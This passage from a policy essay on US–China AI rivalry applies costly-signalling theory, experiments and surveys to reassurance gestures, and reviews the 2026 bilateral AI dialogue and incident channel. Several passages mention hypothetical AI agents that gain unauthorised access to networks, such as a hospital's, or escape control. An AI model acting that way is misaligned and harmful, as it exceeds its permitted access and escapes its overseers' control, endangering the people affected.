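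The two sides first deal with a smaller matter, such as one category of chips, and then with a larger one. Suppose each side thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is a security seeker. Each expects a security seeker to cooperate on the first matter and an expander to refuse. If both sides cooperate on the first matter, a security seeker will also cooperate on the second, while an expander will take advantage. If either side refuses on the first, both will refuse on the second. The next table shows the average combined payoff from both rounds for different sizes of the first matter relative to the second.

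| Size of first matter | Security seeker: cooperates / refuses | Expander: cooperates / refuses | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 | Both types cooperate, so cooperation proves nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only a security seeker cooperates |
| 1 | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 | Both types refuse |

An expander will take a first step as small as 0.2 to win trust and exploit the other side later. A first step of 1 is so large that even a security seeker won't risk it. At 0.5 the two types behave differently, so each side learns which type the other is.

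If the level of trust, t, is below one half, the first step has to lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.4 to about 0.67 with 20% trust, but only 0.2 to 0.25 with 10% trust. Kydd could therefore claim that security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however distrustful they are. But deep distrust requires a smaller step and leaves much less room to misjudge its size.

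Offensive realists, scholars who think states have to assume the worst about one another, doubt that leaders can hit this range in practice. A government would have to estimate how much its rival trusts it and how much a frightened rival and an ambitious one would each lose by making a concession, and the earlier examples showed how badly governments estimate such things.

### Testing the signal in a laboratory

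Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University. Each player knew whether they were a security seeker or an expander, but knew only the chance that the other player was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth from one fifth to twice as much as the second. After the first round, players saw what the other had done and earned 50 cents if they guessed the other's type correctly.

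As Kydd expected, cooperating in the first round revealed more about a player when that round was worth more. When it was worth a fifth of the second round, security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little. When it was worth twice as much as the second, they made nearly 85% of those moves, but few security seekers were willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's value was moderate.

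Security seekers still cooperated much less than the model predicted. With all levels of trust combined, just over 40% of pairs cooperated in the second round at best. With high trust and the best stakes, 54% did. With low trust, 60% to 80% of pairs failed to cooperate even when the stakes were suitable, which counts against Kydd's claim that initial distrust need not matter.

Much of the failure came from people who assumed the worst. Security seekers refused to cooperate 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more. In one of these conditions, cooperating in the first round was worth 91 cents on average and refusing only 65 cents. Players who refused judged the other player correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Practice didn't change behaviour much, so the refusals probably weren't beginners' mistakes.

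The results weaken the inference that a long rivalry must involve an expander. In the most favourable condition, players began with about 67% trust that the other player was a security seeker, yet 46% of pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate. Even if cooperation with an expander always failed, one failure should have lowered a security seeker's trust only to about 48%. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence of an expander, though less so if the first failure caused the later ones.

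The experiment used students playing for small sums of money, so its results may not apply to officials deciding about weapons. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials may reason better, which would bring real governments closer to Kydd's predictions. But officials also face a harder problem, because they have to estimate the payoffs and the chance that the other side is a security seeker, while the experiment told players both exactly.

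### Which Chinese gestures reassure Americans?

Outside a laboratory, the people receiving a signal have to judge how much the sender gave up or risked to send it. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports December 2022 surveys of 1,270 American foreign-policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts included think tank researchers, academics and 255 people who had worked on security, trade or development in the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations.

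The surveys were about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. Respondents read that China's foreign minister had called concerns about it overstated, and most also read a reason for that view. One group read that China was forgiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money. Another read that the programme benefits everyone, including the United States if it wants to join. A third read that China was only doing what the United States does, so criticism was hypocritical. All respondents then rated how threatening the programme was, from 0 to 6.

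- **Debt relief** lowered the rating by 0.5 points among think tank researchers.
- **The appeal to shared benefits** lowered it by about 0.5 points among Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts, who otherwise disagree about China.
- **The appeal to fairness** raised it by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public.

The policymakers, the Americans with the most experience of responding to Chinese gestures, were the hardest to reassure. None of the three messages reassured them, and they saw the programme as more threatening than any other group did, by 0.8 to 1.1 points.

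Kydd's theory explains only part of this. Debt relief is a costly signal, and it did reassure one group. But talk of shared benefits, which costs China nothing, reassured some groups by about as much. Perhaps it gave them a reason to want the programme to succeed but no evidence about China's motives.

The reaction to the fairness message matters for AI because Chinese officials often argue from fairness, claiming a right to develop and asking for rules that bind American companies equally. Lin and Ralston suggest that Americans who do not see China as an equal hear a claim to equal treatment as a demand for more than China deserves. If so, the language that seems most defensive in Beijing sounds most ambitious in Washington. The evidence is indirect, since the survey was about ports and loans and took place only two months after the first chip controls.

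In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun found a similar problem with costly signals. The people who had needed the least reassurance changed their minds the most, so a signal could divide its audience instead of convincing it.

### Who makes the offer, and how

A leader who wants to reassure a rival also has to survive the reaction at home. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), by Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, reports survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to support reconciliation with an enemy when a hawkish president proposed it than when a dovish one did. Respondents also had more confidence in a hawk's judgement that the policy was wise. By that reasoning, a president who has promised to win the AI race can relax a chip rule more easily than one whom voters already suspect of being soft on China.

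Leaders can also choose how to present restraint. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a crisis over disputed islands. Some justifications, including an appeal to China's identity as a peaceful nation, made respondents more willing to accept a decision not to escalate. A leader who can present backing down as a success has less reason to fight on just to avoid embarrassment.

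However, a rival learns less from a concession that is easier to make. If an American president told voters that relaxing a chip rule had won a better deal for farmers, Chinese officials would have less reason to see the change as a sign of peaceful intentions. The president would have to weigh support at home against being believed abroad. Support at home may matter more when the aim is to end a dangerous crisis quickly.

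### What could a government show?

The AI rivalry offers several possible costly signals. Each works only if it would hurt an expander more than a security seeker.

A government could declare how many advanced chips it has and where they are, and let its rival check. An ambitious government planning a secret military project would dislike this, because inspectors might find chips it hadn't declared. But the same data centre can serve a bank or an army, so an accurate declaration reveals much more about what a country could do than about what it intends. It would do most to ease a rival's fear of a sudden, hidden attempt to race ahead.

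A state's limits on its own military use of AI are more closely connected to its intentions. Qi points out that an American directive requires weapons to allow human judgement over the use of force and requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. China has called for human control in its position papers. An ambitious state gives up little by accepting such limits if outsiders can't check them and a later government can drop them. A country would give stronger evidence by buying equipment that physically needs a human to authorise each strike, since replacing it would take time and other countries might notice.

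Governments can build a record of honesty by notifying rivals of AI incidents. Promising to report accidents is easy, but a government that promptly reports an embarrassing one harms itself by doing so, and the rival can check the report against what its own agencies detected. One honest report proves little, but several, including some about accidents the rival would never have discovered, would be hard to explain as a trick.

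Outside evaluators can do something similar for companies. A company that lets an evaluator publish without its approval risks little if it has been careful, but risks a scandal if it hasn't. That makes METR's arrangement with Anthropic a better signal than SecureBio's, which lets Anthropic approve the published review. A Chinese official might still ignore both because the evaluators and the company are all American. Evaluators from several countries would probably be more convincing.

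All these measures reveal more when inspectors can see more, but they also expose more secrets. Suppose a government's trust in its rival starts at 50%, and it proposes one of two inspections. The first counts chips at declared sites. The second examines the software to find out what the chips are doing. The table uses illustrative figures to show how the rival's answer should change the government's trust.

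| Inspection | Security seekers who accept | Expanders who accept | Trust after acceptance | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Opening the software | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Accepting the deeper inspection is much more convincing, but most security seekers refuse it to protect commercial and military secrets, which loses them some trust. More of them might accept a method that revealed only the fact in dispute, such as whether a data centre was training a model above an agreed size. If 80% of security seekers accepted it and still only 5% of expanders did, acceptance would raise trust to 94%. Chips that enforce limits on their own use might eventually make this possible, though a government would have to trust whoever designed them.

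### One dialogue with two names

The two governments took a small step towards sharing information in September 2026. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a first round of AI talks in the United States, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams had candid and constructive exchanges during wider consultations on trade.

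By the time Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for incidents. They described the dialogue differently. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese announcement refers only to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

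Trump simply prefers the term "superintelligence", so the difference may mean little, but it could matter if the two sides later disagree about what the talks cover. His administration seems to use the word for AI in general, while researchers use it in a narrower sense that excludes an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network today. A government that wanted to avoid reporting such an accident could use the narrower sense to argue that it fell outside the agreement.

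According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House also did not say in its announcement when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other resources in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents to them. They would also need technical staff and an agreed threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate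 attacks that use AI, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

Qi had recommended in June that such a channel be used only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, faked, contained or spreading. The two sides could exchange the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident they were about its source, any signs that someone had disguised it, and what they had done to stop it. They would leave blame until later. A government that had not finished its own investigation could still send most of this information.

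### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences and would go on competing.

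Two days later, a China Daily editorial complained that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. The editorial still argued that cooperation should come first and that both sides could keep their competition within limits. On 16 November the United States issued the remote-access rule, a new restriction that could offset any goodwill from Bessent's speech.

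Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In China's account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

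The reported agreement would go further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement's requirements are unclear. They might let a commander approve a whole operation once and leave the AI to choose hundreds of targets, or they might require a commander to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

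By Kydd's standard, these steps reveal little about motives. An expander would also open a channel and support human control in general terms, since neither requires it to give up much. The channel may reveal more once something goes wrong and each side can see what the other reports. These steps can still be useful, because even two expansionist governments would benefit from early warning about an escaped AI agent. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said at a panel discussion that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He thought talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

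The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed on the Chinese news site Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods was a step in that direction, and it required less of both governments than a common rule would. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, The Straits Times reported.

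### Talks between unofficial experts

Scholars, retired officials and researchers from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track II talks. Qi writes that Track II talks on AI have been extensive and have already had some effect on policy, and wants both governments to take the results more seriously when they plan their forces.

If an official floats a concession, the other side may treat it as a promise, or rivals at home may treat it as weakness. An academic can raise the same idea and drop it if it goes badly. But that freedom limits what unofficial talks can show about motives, because participants risk little by sounding peaceful and can't bind anyone in government. Some may also say only what their government would want them to say.

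The talks may be most useful for correcting guesses. Jackson wants American officials to ask how each new restriction or military exercise will make the United States more secure, and how it will affect China's view of American intentions. When China does something unwelcome, he wants them to ask how far it is responding to an American action. He takes this idea from the scholars Kenneth Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, who called it "security dilemma sensibility". It is the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear, and that one's own actions may have caused that fear.

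Officials who try this alone may imagine a rival with the motives they already suspected, as the experiments on perspective taking suggested. Chinese and American experts in the same room can ask each other instead. They could, for example, work through an imaginary attack by an escaped AI agent. Each side would write down what it would assume about the other in the first hour and what information would change its mind.
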